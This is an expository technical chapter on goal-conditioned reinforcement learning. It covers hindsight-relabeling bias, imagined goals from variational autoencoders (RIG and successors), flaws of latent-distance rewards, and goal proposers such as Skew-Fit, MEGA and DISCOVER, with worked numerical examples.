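The simplest way to use a relabeled run is to imitate it. The trainer labels each action with an outcome that followed it, then trains the policy to predict the action from the state and that outcome, as if every run were an expert demonstration. This method, called *outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning*, needs no reward or value function, so it is easier to implement than Q-learning.

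It can also make a policy worse, as Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. They proved that training on relabeled runs has the same effect as two steps:

1. *Averaging.* The data mix runs that had different commanded goals. The method therefore starts from the average of everything the agent does in a state, whatever its goal was.
2. *Improvement.* For each goal, the method multiplies the probability of every action by its Q-value, which here measures how likely the action is to lead to that goal. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

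The improvement step makes the policy at least as good as the averaged one, but averaging can lose more than improvement gains back. Suppose the robot has two working lifts. The left one goes to the mail desk 80% of the time and to the laboratory 20% of the time, and the right one does the reverse. The robot starts out taking the better lift for each goal, so it succeeds on 80% of its errands. If both errands are equally common, averaging produces a policy that takes each lift half the time. Improvement then weights each lift by its chance of reaching the goal, so a robot bound for the mail desk takes the left lift 80% of the time and the right lift 20%. Its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

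Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with one decision, a continuous range of actions and two equally common tasks. In it, the trained policies performed about 13% worse than the policies that had collected the data.

More data can't fix this, because the robot's 68% is already what imitation achieves with unlimited data and a perfect network. The policy reproduces the proportions in the data, and those proportions are the problem. Collecting new runs with this policy doesn't help the robot either. The average over both errands is again half and half, so the next policy is identical. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in some environments each new round makes the policy worse.

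The second theorem of Blier and Ollivier applies only to Q-learning, so it gives no guarantee for a policy trained by imitation. Suppose two routes always reach the mail desk, one of them ten steps longer, and the log contains both equally often. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy trained by imitation takes the longer route about a quarter of the time, while Q-learning would always take the shorter one.

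Averaging does harm when different goals require different actions in the same state, especially for goals that the trainer rarely commands. It has no effect if runs for different goals pass through different states, and it can help if the goals require similar actions. In a small navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. The agent trained by imitation learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one. A good overall success rate can hide this problem, so a developer who suspects it should check the success rate for each goal.

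Their fix trains a second policy that predicts the action from the state alone. Dividing the goal-conditioned prediction by this one cancels the average and leaves a value proportional to the Q-value. The method then multiplies the result by the probabilities of the policy that collected the data. For example, the robot now chooses the left lift 80% of the time for the mail desk, so the ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the left lift and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the right. Multiplying them by the current 80% and 20% and rescaling gives the left lift 94%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%.

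On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, this repair raised the median result by only 3%. The gain was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. If so, good benchmark results for imitation are weak evidence of how well it would work for a robot that spends most of its day on one task.

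Another option is to learn values instead of relying on imitation alone. In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) found that Q-learning did better than imitation on the same kind of relabeled data. Adding imitation to Q-learning made the results worse unless the policy imitated only actions that brought the agent closer to the goal according to the Q-values.

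Work from 2025 moves imitation in the same direction. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* adds an explicit step that maximizes the chance of reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues keep the imitation but add negative feedback when a run misses its commanded goal, to make the policy less likely to repeat those actions.

### Choosing a remedy

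The remedies differ in what they cost and where they work:

| Remedy | Cost | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights (Schramm and colleagues) | About 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update | The proof assumes that the agent observes everything that affects the outcome |
| Unbiased updates (Blier and Ollivier) | Noisier learning | Failed at pushing a box with a robot arm, which HER could do, and in the simulated space above 15 dimensions |
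| Repaired imitation (Eysenbach and colleagues) | A second policy to train | The guarantee requires discarding many relabeled runs, which the main experiments did not do |
| Q-learning in place of imitation (Zhang and Stadie) | A value function to train and tune | Still has hindsight bias if outcomes depend on chance |

Ordinary HER with Q-learning is a sensible default when outcomes are nearly deterministic. Otherwise, importance weights seem the best-supported choice, because USHER kept HER's ability to learn difficult robot tasks and δ-DQN did not. The condition assumed in USHER's proof may matter less than it appears. In the throwing task, the wind was fixed at the start of each run and hidden from the robot, which violates that condition, and USHER still beat HER. A developer who cares about only one goal can avoid the averaging problem more simply by commanding that goal in every run.

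### What tests from 2026 have found

Many goal-conditioned methods still fail when outcomes depend on chance. A standard benchmark, OGBench, includes mazes where two teleporters send the agent to one of three exits at random. One exit is a dead end, so an agent can reach its goal reliably only if it learns to avoid the teleporters, as *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) points out.

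Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, ran seven earlier methods on five tests in these mazes. All the methods learned from fixed logs of past runs. None of the seven succeeded more than 53% of the time on any test, while a new planner succeeded 90% to 99% of the time. Bae and colleagues blame the low success rates on "path mirage", in which an agent commits to a route that worked in the logs only by luck.

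They also varied the number of teleporters. HIQL, one of the earlier methods, did well when it learned from long runs in a maze without teleporters, but its success fell substantially as they added them. When it learned from short runs in mazes with teleporters, it succeeded about 33% of the time. That is the chance of landing at one particular exit out of three, which strongly suggests that the agent was gambling on where a teleporter would send it.

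Hindsight bias would produce this pattern, and HIQL does train on goals taken from later in the same run. But the experiment doesn't show that relabeling is responsible. HIQL's training also gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected than to those that are worse, which would make a lucky teleport look good even without relabeling. Separating the two possible causes would require changing how HIQL picks its goals while keeping everything else the same.

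The new planner finds places in the logs where similar runs diverge widely and uses them as landmarks. It rules out a landmark if any logged run went from there to a dead end for the current goal. When Bae and colleagues kept the landmarks but scored routes by ordinary learned values, success fell from 91% to 44%. The rule may be too cautious for some uses, since it rejects a landmark even when the chance of a dead end is one in a thousand.

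*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different error. It affects contrastive RL, the method that learns to tell real futures from random ones, on tasks where a fall or collision ends the run. Every action gets a positive example drawn from the states between it and the failure, however few there are. If the robot falls soon after an action, the few states it reached before falling therefore count as much as a long, stable future.

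The correct weight for a future that lasts L steps is 1 − γᴸ. With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.10 for a robot that falls after 10 steps and 0.99 for one that stays up for 500, so standard training gives the short future about ten times too much influence. Li and colleagues prove that on such tasks the method never underestimates the value of reaching a goal and generally overestimates it. Unlike hindsight bias, this error doesn't depend on chance, so an action that always leads to the goal and then to a fall would also look too good.

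Their correction adds a small network that estimates how much longer a run will last after an action, learning only from which runs ended in failure. The agent then prefers actions that score well on both survival and reaching the goal. Li and colleagues tested it on twelve tasks with runs of up to 1,000 steps. They made the walking tasks harder with slippery floors and, for the humanoid, weaker joints. The humanoid's time at its goal rose from 22 steps to 266 on open ground, and from 8 to 474 on a course with pits. Training took only 2.8% longer.

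Without the correction, some four-legged robots reached their goals almost as often as with it, but soon fell or hit something. Counting only the goals reached would have missed most of this problem. Uncorrected humanoids usually fell early throughout training, probably because short, failed runs filled the replay buffer and the agent kept learning from them. In a comparison of network depths, corrected networks with 8 layers did as well as or better than uncorrected ones with 64 on every task. With the correction, the share of runs that reached the goal at least once rose on seven tasks and fell on five. Li and colleagues note that their agents still explore some parts of the goal space much less than others.

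## Having the agent imagine goals to practise

Relabeling changes what an agent learns from a finished run, but someone still has to choose which goals to command. In most of the experiments described so far, these goals came from a range or list that the builder knew in advance, such as positions on a table or the 512 conditions in CraftaxGC. A builder who doesn't know what users will ask for has no such list. The problem is worse for a robot that sees only through a camera, because its training system doesn't know where any object is. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduced RIG, a method in which the robot generates its own goals and practises reaching them before any user supplies a real one.

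### Why raw images are not enough

A robot with a camera can take an image as its goal. The user arranges the objects on a table as they should end up, photographs them and gives the robot the photo. But training requires thousands of practice goals, each with a reward, and both are hard to get from raw images. Randomly generated pixels don't work as goals, because almost every such image is noise that no arrangement of objects could produce.

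An obvious reward is based on the pixel-by-pixel difference between the current image and the goal image. Suppose a dark puck covers 20 pixels of a white table. The images differ in 40 pixels, 20 where the puck is and 20 where it should be, whether the puck lies just beside its target or at the far end of the table. The reward therefore stays flat until the puck starts to overlap its target, and an arm that covers hundreds of pixels affects it far more than the puck does. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) points out that distance gives a useful signal when the goals are object positions instead.

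### How a variational autoencoder generates goals

RIG gets both its goals and its rewards from a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learn from a collection of images. The encoder compresses each image s into a short list of numbers, which is a point in a *latent space*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they define. Training maximizes

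E[log p(s|z)] − β · KL(q(z|s) ‖ p(z)).

Here z is the random draw, q(z|s) is the encoder's distribution for image s, and p(s|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original image. The *prior* p(z) is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The first term rewards rebuilding the image accurately. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β is the weight of this penalty.

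For a single number, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An encoding with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero divergence but carries no information about the image. An encoding with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 is much more specific and has a divergence of about 3.8. With β = 5, the value Nair and colleagues used, the penalty is about 19.

This penalty keeps the encodings close together around the centre, so a random draw from the prior usually decodes to a plausible image. It also tends to place similar images near each other, because the noise in z does less harm when neighbouring points decode to similar images. Distances in the latent space can therefore serve as a reward. Nair and colleagues found that distances in an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks this penalty, often failed to produce meaningful behaviour. However, the encoder may drop details that affect few pixels, even if they matter to the user.

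### The method step by step

1. *Collect images.* The robot moves at random while the camera records.
2. *Train the encoder.* The trainer fits the VAE to these images, then fits a bell curve to the resulting encodings, which never match the standard prior exactly.
3. *Imagine a goal.* The trainer draws a latent goal z_g from the fitted curve. There is no need to decode it into a picture.
4. *Act.* At each step, the encoder converts the camera image to z, and the policy π(a|z,z_g) chooses an action, with some random variation.
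5. *Compute the reward.* The encoder converts the next image to z′. The reward is −‖z′ − z_g‖, so it rises as the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks.
6. *Relabel.* In the training data, half of the goals are new draws from the model and half are later states from the same run. The trainer recomputes the rewards and updates the networks with TD3, a refinement of DDPG.
7. *Refine the encoder.* From time to time, the trainer updates the VAE on a mixture of old and new images, because a better policy reaches places that random movement did not.

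After training, the encoder converts the user's photo into a latent goal, and the policy pursues it like any imagined one.

The graded reward makes randomly drawn goals more useful for relabeling because latent distance gives a step an informative score for any goal. With a sparse reward, a step relabeled with a random goal almost always counts as a failure, and random substitute goals did worst in the 2017 experiments. The model draws its goals without regard to how the run ended, so they add no hindsight bias, though the other half of the substitute goals, taken from later states, still can.

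Nair and colleagues also tested this mixture without a VAE, on simulated robot tasks with known object positions. Taking half of the substitute goals from later states and half from the whole goal space worked better than taking all of them from later states, even with sparse rewards. The mixture also worked reasonably well with distance-based rewards, where HER alone often failed. The choice of substitute goals may therefore partly explain why shaped rewards failed in 2017.

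### What the RIG experiments found

In the simulated tasks, a seven-jointed arm had to reach a point, push one puck, push two pucks, open a door or pick up a ball. The training system received only camera images. To test a policy, Nair and colleagues gave it an image of the scene with everything in its target position, then measured how far the arm and objects ended up from those positions.

RIG beat every other image-based method and was the only one to find a workable solution on the hardest tasks. It performed almost as well as an "oracle" that received the true positions and a reward based on them. With two pucks it beat the oracle, probably because the oracle's reward had local optima, where every small change lowers the reward.

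The comparison with HER is less informative than it looks. Nair and colleagues had to adapt the earlier methods to work from goal images, and their version of HER used pixel distance as its reward instead of a sparse success signal. RIG's lead may therefore come more from the better reward than from the imagined goals. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the work, also questioned the modified baselines. However, the competing methods had the advantage of practising on real images from the same distribution as the test goals.

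Nair and colleagues also changed one part of RIG at a time. On the pushing task, latent distance worked better as a reward than pixel distance. It also worked better than a scaled distance that divides the difference in each latent dimension by the encoder's spread in that dimension. In theory, the scaled distance measures how probable the goal is given the current image. But a spread of 0.01 multiplies the difference by 100, and Nair and colleagues suspect that such large rewards made learning harder.

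In the relabeling test, using only later states or only goals from the model worked much better than not relabeling, and an equal mixture of the two worked best by a wide margin. Two NIPS reviewers noticed that later states alone did better than model goals alone. Imagined goals therefore work best as a supplement to hindsight relabeling.

A policy that works from images can also handle different numbers of objects, because the number of pixels stays the same. Nair and colleagues trained a policy with two pucks always on the table, then tested it with zero, one or two. It did as well as when every test had two pucks, though they didn't compare it with another method in this experiment.

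Finally, they trained a physical arm, which learned to reach positions shown in images after 10,000 steps, or about an hour of practice, and nearly matched the oracle. Pushing a puck took about 25,000 steps. In 15 test runs, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its target with RIG and 14.9 cm with the HER baseline.

### Goals the agent cannot reach

RIG's model learns from every image in the collection and does not take the robot's current scene as an input. This does little harm if the scene is always the same. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) gave the puck a random colour in each episode. RIG could then imagine a red puck when only a blue one was on the table, a goal the robot could not reach by pushing. RIG never improved on its initial random policy. A builder can check for this problem by decoding a sample of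 latent goals and seeing whether they show the objects that are present.

The fix was to split the encoding into two parts. The *context*, z_c, comes from the first image of the episode, and z_t describes the current image. The training objective penalizes information in z_t but not in z_c, so the penalty is lowest when z_c holds everything that stays fixed during an episode, such as the puck's colour and the lighting, and z_t holds only what changes, such as the puck's position. To imagine a goal, the algorithm keeps the context and samples a new z_t. Relabeling also keeps the context, so an episode with a blue puck receives only goals with a blue puck.

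With this change, the agent did nearly as well as the oracle in the simulated task. On a physical arm that practised with 20 objects, the median distance from the target fell from 17.1 cm with RIG to 14.0 cm, but each method had only ten runs and the results varied widely. The gain was clearer in a larger set of 40 runs, scored by the object's position in the camera image, where the average error fell from 94 pixels to 57. The arm did at least as well on objects it had never handled.

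Even with the right objects, the model can imagine an impossible goal, such as a block floating in mid-air or sunk into the table. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) separates the latent variables for physics from those for appearance and builds known physical rules into the decoder. The system draws several candidate goals, scores each for physical validity and for reachability from the current state, and picks one with probability proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose a nearby position scores 0.9 for validity and 0.8 for reachability, a distant one 0.9 and 0.1, and a floating block 0.05 and 0.8. The products are 0.72, 0.09 and 0.04, so the system picks the nearby position about 85% of the time.

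The evidence for this fix is mixed. In the table of final results, the error was 45% lower than RIG's on reaching, 13% lower on pick-and-place and 10% lower on pushing. The learning curves show much larger gains, including 64% on pushing, and Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The builder also has to supply physical rules for each type of task, such as friction for pushing and gravity for lifting, which makes the method less general than RIG.

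Newer generators have the same problem. *FATE* (2026) describes practice tasks written by language models that look coherent but can't be completed, because a target is out of reach or a collision is easy to overlook. Its remedy is to check each task and try to repair the faulty ones before the robot wastes time on them. The opposite problem also occurs, since goals that resemble places already visited can confine practice to a small region, as Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) found in *Imagine Beyond!*

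### When latent distance measures the wrong thing

In the pushing results of Nguyen and colleagues, the contextual version of RIG finished at a latent distance of 0.000 from its goals, a perfect score by its own reward. Yet it left the puck farther from the target than any other method did. Perhaps the encoder gave almost the same encoding to every image. A reward that improves while the object stays in the wrong place is a warning sign, so a builder should measure real positions in at least some test runs.

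A more common cause is the robot's own arm. The arm covers many pixels, so the encoder has to represent it, and the robot can earn reward by matching the arm's pose in the goal image without moving the object. In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) removed the arm and background from the images, then used a second VAE to compute goals and rewards from the object alone. When the arm hides the object, nothing remains in the image, so they added a network with memory that infers the object's position from earlier frames. On several simulated tasks, the agent learned much faster than with RIG. The method assumes a fixed background and a user who doesn't care where the arm ends up.

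Latent distance can also be small between points separated by a wall. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) tested latent distance with a modern encoder pretrained on a large set of general images. Their agent plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts the next encoding after each action, instead of learning a policy. It tries many short action sequences in the model and picks the one predicted to end nearest the goal. In a simulation of two rooms joined by a doorway, a ball just across the wall from the goal is close to it in latent distance. The agent succeeded in 21 of 25 trials when the goal was in the same room but only 6 of 25 when it was in the other room.

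They kept the encoder and added a small network that adjusts the encodings before measuring distance. The agent starts near each goal, where the original distance works well enough. In a successful run, later images should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so the small network learns to give them lower distances. The agent then repeats the process from farther away. Success rose to 24 of 25 with the goal in the other room, and from 54% to 98% overall. The method doesn't need the true path lengths, but it does need a signal of success and a way to start the agent close to its goals.

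Planners of this kind still usually use straight-line latent distance, according to *Progress-JEPA* (2026). *GoalLadder* (2025) still uses it as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) found that this distance is a poor indicator of progress when the goal is far away, and replaced it with a learned estimate of the time remaining.

Tasks with several stages are harder still. A robot that has to put a cup in a bowl must first reach for the cup, which can make the scene look less like the finished one. In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) gave a planner real photos of the finished task, and it failed in all 80 trials on a physical arm. They then used a video model to generate six intermediate images from the current view and a written instruction. With these as successive goals, the same planner succeeded in 55% of trials. Success rose to 69% when a trained policy supplied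 the starting point for the planner's search for actions, although that policy alone succeeded in 14%.

This system uses imagined images to guide the robot during the task, not as practice goals, but they can also be unreachable. In a simulated pushing task, replacing them with images from an expert's run raised success by 10 percentage points on short tasks and 30 on longer ones. The imagined images may have done worse because they were unreachable, poorly timed or low in quality.

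### What a goal image can and cannot express

A goal image can specify any arrangement the camera can see, including details that are hard to put into words. The robot model π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes generated images of the near future as well as written instructions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but an image can show it. A separate model generates each image from the robot's current view, much as contextual RIG bases its goals on the first image of an episode.

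A single image shows little about how to reach the result. It can't specify that the robot should work quickly, avoid spilling anything or keep away from a person on the way, so π0.7 also receives labels for speed, quality and mistakes. An image can't express an ongoing objective either, such as staying in a lane while driving, an example one of the NIPS reviewers raised. It also leaves out whatever the camera can't detect, such as whether a door is locked.

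An image also specifies too much. A user who would accept a mug anywhere on a shelf has to photograph it in one particular place, and the photo fixes the lighting and the position of the arm too. If the delivery robot receives a photo of itself at a desk with a charger beside it, the photo doesn't show whether the user cares about the desk or the charger. Goals that cover a whole set of states need a different format.

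## Spreading practice over everything the agent can reach

A system that invents goals from its own experience tends to invent familiar ones. RIG samples its goals from a model of the images the robot has already seen, and early in training most of those show the scene close to how it started. Practising these goals adds more such images to the training data, which makes the next model even more likely to produce them. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) reports that RIG's imagined goals always showed the door closed in a door-opening task, and often showed the puck in its starting position in a pushing task. The paper notes that the original RIG experiments avoided the problem by pretraining the encoder on images drawn uniformly from everything the environment allowed, which is possible only if someone already knows what the robot can reach.

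A remedy has to change the *goal proposer*, the part of the training system that chooses which goals the agent practises. Skew-Fit's proposer is designed for even *goal coverage*, which means spreading practice evenly over all reachable goals.

### An objective for coverage

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

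measured in bits. Suppose the delivery robot ends 70% of its practice runs in room 1, 20% in room 2, 8% in room 3 and 2% in room 4. The entropy is 1.23 bits. It would be 2 bits if the robot ended up in all four rooms equally often, which is the maximum for four outcomes, and zero if it always ended up in the same one.

High entropy isn't enough, because a robot that picks a room at random on every run also scores 2 bits and is useless to anyone with a parcel for room 3. The robot's final state S should also depend on the commanded goal G. The conditional entropy H(S|G) is the uncertainty that remains about S once G is known. Pong and colleagues combine the two requirements in a quantity called *mutual information*:

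I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

The two versions are equal because the joint entropy of S and G can be split in two ways, as H(G) + H(S|G) or as H(S) + H(G|S). Setting these equal and rearranging gives the formula.

In the first version, H(S) is high when the agent ends up in many different places, and −H(S|G) is high when the command determines which. In the second, H(G) is high when the practice goals are varied, and −H(G|S) is high when the agent reaches them, because the command can then be inferred from where a run ended. The second version is easier to optimize because the goal proposer can raise H(G) while ordinary goal-conditioned training lowers H(G|S).

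A robot that receives each of the four rooms as its goal equally often and always gets there scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The random wanderer scores 2 − 2 = 0. A robot that only receives room 1 as its goal, and always reaches it, scores 0 − 0 = 0. Mutual information can also be high when the robot goes to the wrong rooms. A robot that always went to room 2 when told to go to room 1, to room 3 when told to go to room 2, and so on would also score 2 bits. The training reward rules this out by comparing the final state with the goal.

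### Giving rare states more weight

Choosing goals uniformly would be trivial with a list of reachable states. A robot with a camera has no such list, so Skew-Fit builds up an approximation from experience:

1. Command goals from the current generative model and collect the states the robot visits.
2. Use the model to estimate the density q(s) of each state, and give the state a weight of q(s)^α, where α is negative.
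3. Draw a new set of states in proportion to these weights.
4. Fit the next model to this set, take new goals from it, and repeat.

The true density of a state depends on the environment and on everything the policy does, so computing it would require an accurate model of both. Skew-Fit uses the generative model's estimate instead. With α = 0, the weights have no effect. With α = −1, they cancel the imbalance completely if the estimate is exact:

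| Room | Share of visits | Share of goals, α = −0.5 | Share of goals, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 49% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 25% |

With α = −0.5, each room's new share is proportional to the square root of its old share. The square root is √0.7 = 0.84 for room 1 and √0.02 = 0.14 for room 4. Dividing these by the sum of all four square roots, 1.71, gives new shares of 49% and 8%. If the robot reaches its new goals, the four rooms' shares become 37%, 27%, 21% and 15% after another round.

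The slower correction is safer when the estimates are poor, because a state to which the model wrongly assigns a probability near zero would otherwise get an enormous weight. For the same reason, Pong and colleagues trained the model without reweighting at the start of their image experiments.

The goal distribution provably converges to a uniform one over the valid states, even though nobody specifies those states in advance. The proof assumes a state space of limited size, unlimited samples in each round and some chance of ending up in every state. The policy and the model must also respond smoothly to changes in what they learn from. If the density estimates are exact, any α from −1 up to but not including 0 works. If they aren't, the estimated and true log densities must be positively correlated, and α must be close enough to zero.

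The theorem also assumes that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as the goals it receives. Without this assumption, a policy could ignore its goal and stay in one place. The theorem therefore shows that the proposer will spread its goals if the policy responds to them, but not that training will produce such a policy. In practice, the proposer and the policy have to improve together.

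### What the Skew-Fit experiments found

Pong and colleagues first tested the proposer on its own, in a simulated maze of four rooms with a policy that reached its goals almost perfectly. With α = 0, most goals stayed near the start, while Skew-Fit soon spread them almost evenly over the maze. In the next test, the agent, a simulated four-legged "ant", also had to learn the policy. It had to walk to given positions in a labyrinth where moving at random would not take it far. Skew-Fit was the only method to make significant progress. The other goal proposers mostly proposed goals near the start. A bonus for visiting new states didn't help either, because it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

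The ant experiment used α = −2.5, which is outside the range the proof covers for exact estimates. With the delivery robot's exact shares of visits, this value would put 86% of practice in room 4 and less than 1% in room 1. Good exploration may therefore require favoring rarely visited places over an even spread.

On image-based tasks with a simulated arm, Skew-Fit also beat RIG and the other proposers. In the pushing task, it roughly halved the final distance between the puck and its target compared with the same method at α = 0. The clearest evidence of how it works comes from a task in which the arm had to pick up an object. After the first 100,000 steps, the rate of pickups rose significantly with Skew-Fit but hardly rose with most other methods. A few chance pickups added images of the raised object to the collection, and the reweighting made these images frequent goals, so the arm practised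 lifting. However, the test goals in these tasks were drawn uniformly from the valid states, which suits a method designed for uniform coverage. A user who mostly wanted things left near where they started would benefit less.

The last test used a physical arm and a real door, with no human guidance or task-specific reward. With Skew-Fit, the arm opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after about five and a half. With plain RIG, it began opening the door only after five hours. Pong and colleagues trained just one agent with each method, so luck may explain part of the gap, but the result is consistent with the simulations.

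### Choosing goals at the frontier

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that practicing on evenly spread goals is too slow when the user's goals are far away. Most of the practice goals fall in the interior of the region the agent can reach, in places it already knows well. Their method, MEGA, sets goals at the edge of that region.

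Because relabeling lets the agent learn about any goal from any run, its practice goals don't have to resemble the ones it will later be given. They only need to produce a variety of outcomes in the replay buffer. MEGA therefore chooses goals to maximize the entropy of the outcomes achieved so far. Before each run, it draws 100 past outcomes, discards those whose low Q-values suggest the agent may not be able to reach them again, and sets the rarest remaining one as the goal. Once the agent reaches it, the agent acts more randomly for the rest of the run, which sometimes takes it somewhere new. In the four-room example, MEGA would choose room 4 every time until another room became the rarest.

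In a two-dimensional maze, MEGA reached the far corner after about 2,000 runs, while none of the other selection rules solved the maze in a million steps. One of those rules was a simplified stand-in for Skew-Fit that sampled almost evenly from past outcomes. MEGA also solved a version of pick-and-place in which every target was at least 20 cm in the air. HER had managed that task only with easier targets or a head start. A variant called OMEGA, which gradually switches to the user's goals as the agent's achievements begin to overlap them, learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations.

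Other proposers choose goals based on how well the agent is doing instead of where it has been. Goal GAN, an earlier method, favours goals of intermediate difficulty. Pitis and colleagues adapted the idea by training a network to predict whether the agent would succeed. This version was the only rival method to solve their ant maze, probably because that maze is a single bent corridor. In the open maze, it explored deeply in some directions and neglected easier goals that could have revealed other routes.

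A difficulty rule can also get stuck on a goal that depends on a coin toss, since the success rate stays at 50% however long the agent practises. A proposer based on *learning progress* avoids this by favouring goals whose success rate is changing. It would choose a goal that has gone from 20% to 45% over one that stays at 0%, 50% or 100%. However, it is hard to measure progress on thousands of goals without attempting each one many times. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on a language model learn to predict its own competence. The agent used similarities in meaning between goals, so practice on one goal also informed its predictions about related ones. *MAGELLAN* was the only method they tested that let the agent fully master a large goal space that changed during training.

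### Can a single goal do the same job?

The single-goal experiments of Liu and colleagues challenge all of these proposers, because contrastive RL agents did better with one distant goal than with a hand-picked range of goals. The number of different places to which the agents had moved the object also levelled off once they succeeded reliably, so exploration slowed without anyone scheduling it.

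Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain much of this. Contrastive RL represents each state s as a list of numbers ψ(s). They show that, if training aligns the representation of each action with the average representation of the states that follow it, the policy acts as though it received a reward of

ψ(s) · ψ(g)

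in every state. This product is high when the state's representation resembles the goal's. At the start, all the representations are nearly identical, so every place looks like the goal. Contrastive training then has to tell the visited states apart. Whatever they have in common is no help with that, so their shared resemblance to the goal fades. Places where the agent has been without finding the goal lose their attraction, and it moves on to others. When it finally reaches the goal, training makes the states along the successful route resemble the goal again.

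Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by changing the representations directly. They gave one patch of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, and the agent often detoured into it, even on runs that ended at the real goal. The effect doesn't require a neural network, since an agent using a simple table with 16 numbers per state also explored well. That agent needed about 100 times more samples when a single similarity score replaced the 16 numbers, which supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that the learned representations drive exploration.

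In another test with the table version, the agent pursued either one unreachable goal or a new random goal in each run. With random goals, many states still somewhat resembled the unreachable goal, and the agent often got stuck in small areas. But the random goals were random lists of numbers, so this test doesn't show how single-goal exploration compares with Skew-Fit or MEGA, which choose goals for their rarity.

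Pursuing a single goal doesn't reliably lead to full coverage either. The table version eventually covered the whole maze while pursuing an unreachable goal. But when Liu and colleagues gave a neural-network agent an impossible goal, it seemed to head toward it, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored.

Newer results also suggest that a single goal gives too little guidance on the longest tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) fixed the goal at the most distant point in each of two ant mazes. Of five existing methods, only contrastive RL and a planner that searches a graph of landmarks had any success. A new method, C-Slerp, did better than both. It uses contrastive representations to infer waypoints between the agent and its goal, and adjusts their number as the remaining distance changes. That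 adjustment seems to matter, since versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on stacking eight cubes.

If the builder knows the one goal that matters, contrastive RL with adaptive waypoints looks more promising than practising every goal the agent can reach. Broad practice makes more sense when nobody knows what users will ask for.

### What uniform coverage leaves out

Coverage gives equal weight to every reachable state, whether or not anyone would want the agent to go there. The practice this requires grows quickly as the goal space gains dimensions. If each dimension has 10 distinguishable positions, there are 100 goals to cover in two dimensions and a million in six.

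Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, add usefulness to the choice of goals. Their method has a known target g\*, and before each run it picks the previously achieved goal g with the highest value of

w · [V(s₀,g) + σ(s₀,g)] + (1 − w) · [V(g,g\*) + σ(g,g\*)].

V(s₀,g) is high if the agent can get from its starting state s₀ to g, and V(g,g\*) is high if g appears close to the target g\*. A group of networks estimates each value, and σ measures how much their estimates disagree, so goals with uncertain values get a bonus. The method adjusts the weight w so that the agent reaches about half of its practice goals.

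In mazes of two to six dimensions, MEGA and the other undirected proposers succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three. DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six. It also learned faster than the undirected proposers on ant and robot-arm tasks. However, someone has to name a target, or at least a range of likely ones, because DISCOVER can't judge how useful a goal is without that information.

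Some variety is also outside the agent's control. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen that constantly shows new random pictures and so always looks novel. Suppose room 4 has a screen with 100 possible pictures and the other three rooms always look the same. A uniform spread over the 103 distinct camera images would put 97% of the practice goals in room 4. The robot could reach the right room every time but match the picture only by luck. Even with perfect coverage of the images, I(S;G), the objective that justified seeking coverage, would then be only about 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even spread over rooms.

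Bastankhah and colleagues measured this kind of distraction by adding a random coordinate to one room of a maze. An agent with a novelty bonus visited 91% of the enlarged set of states, while a single-goal agent visited 36%. The novelty-seeking agent also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. In this small maze, the noise lowered the success rate only modestly, by about 11% for the novelty-seeking agent and 8% for the single-goal agent.

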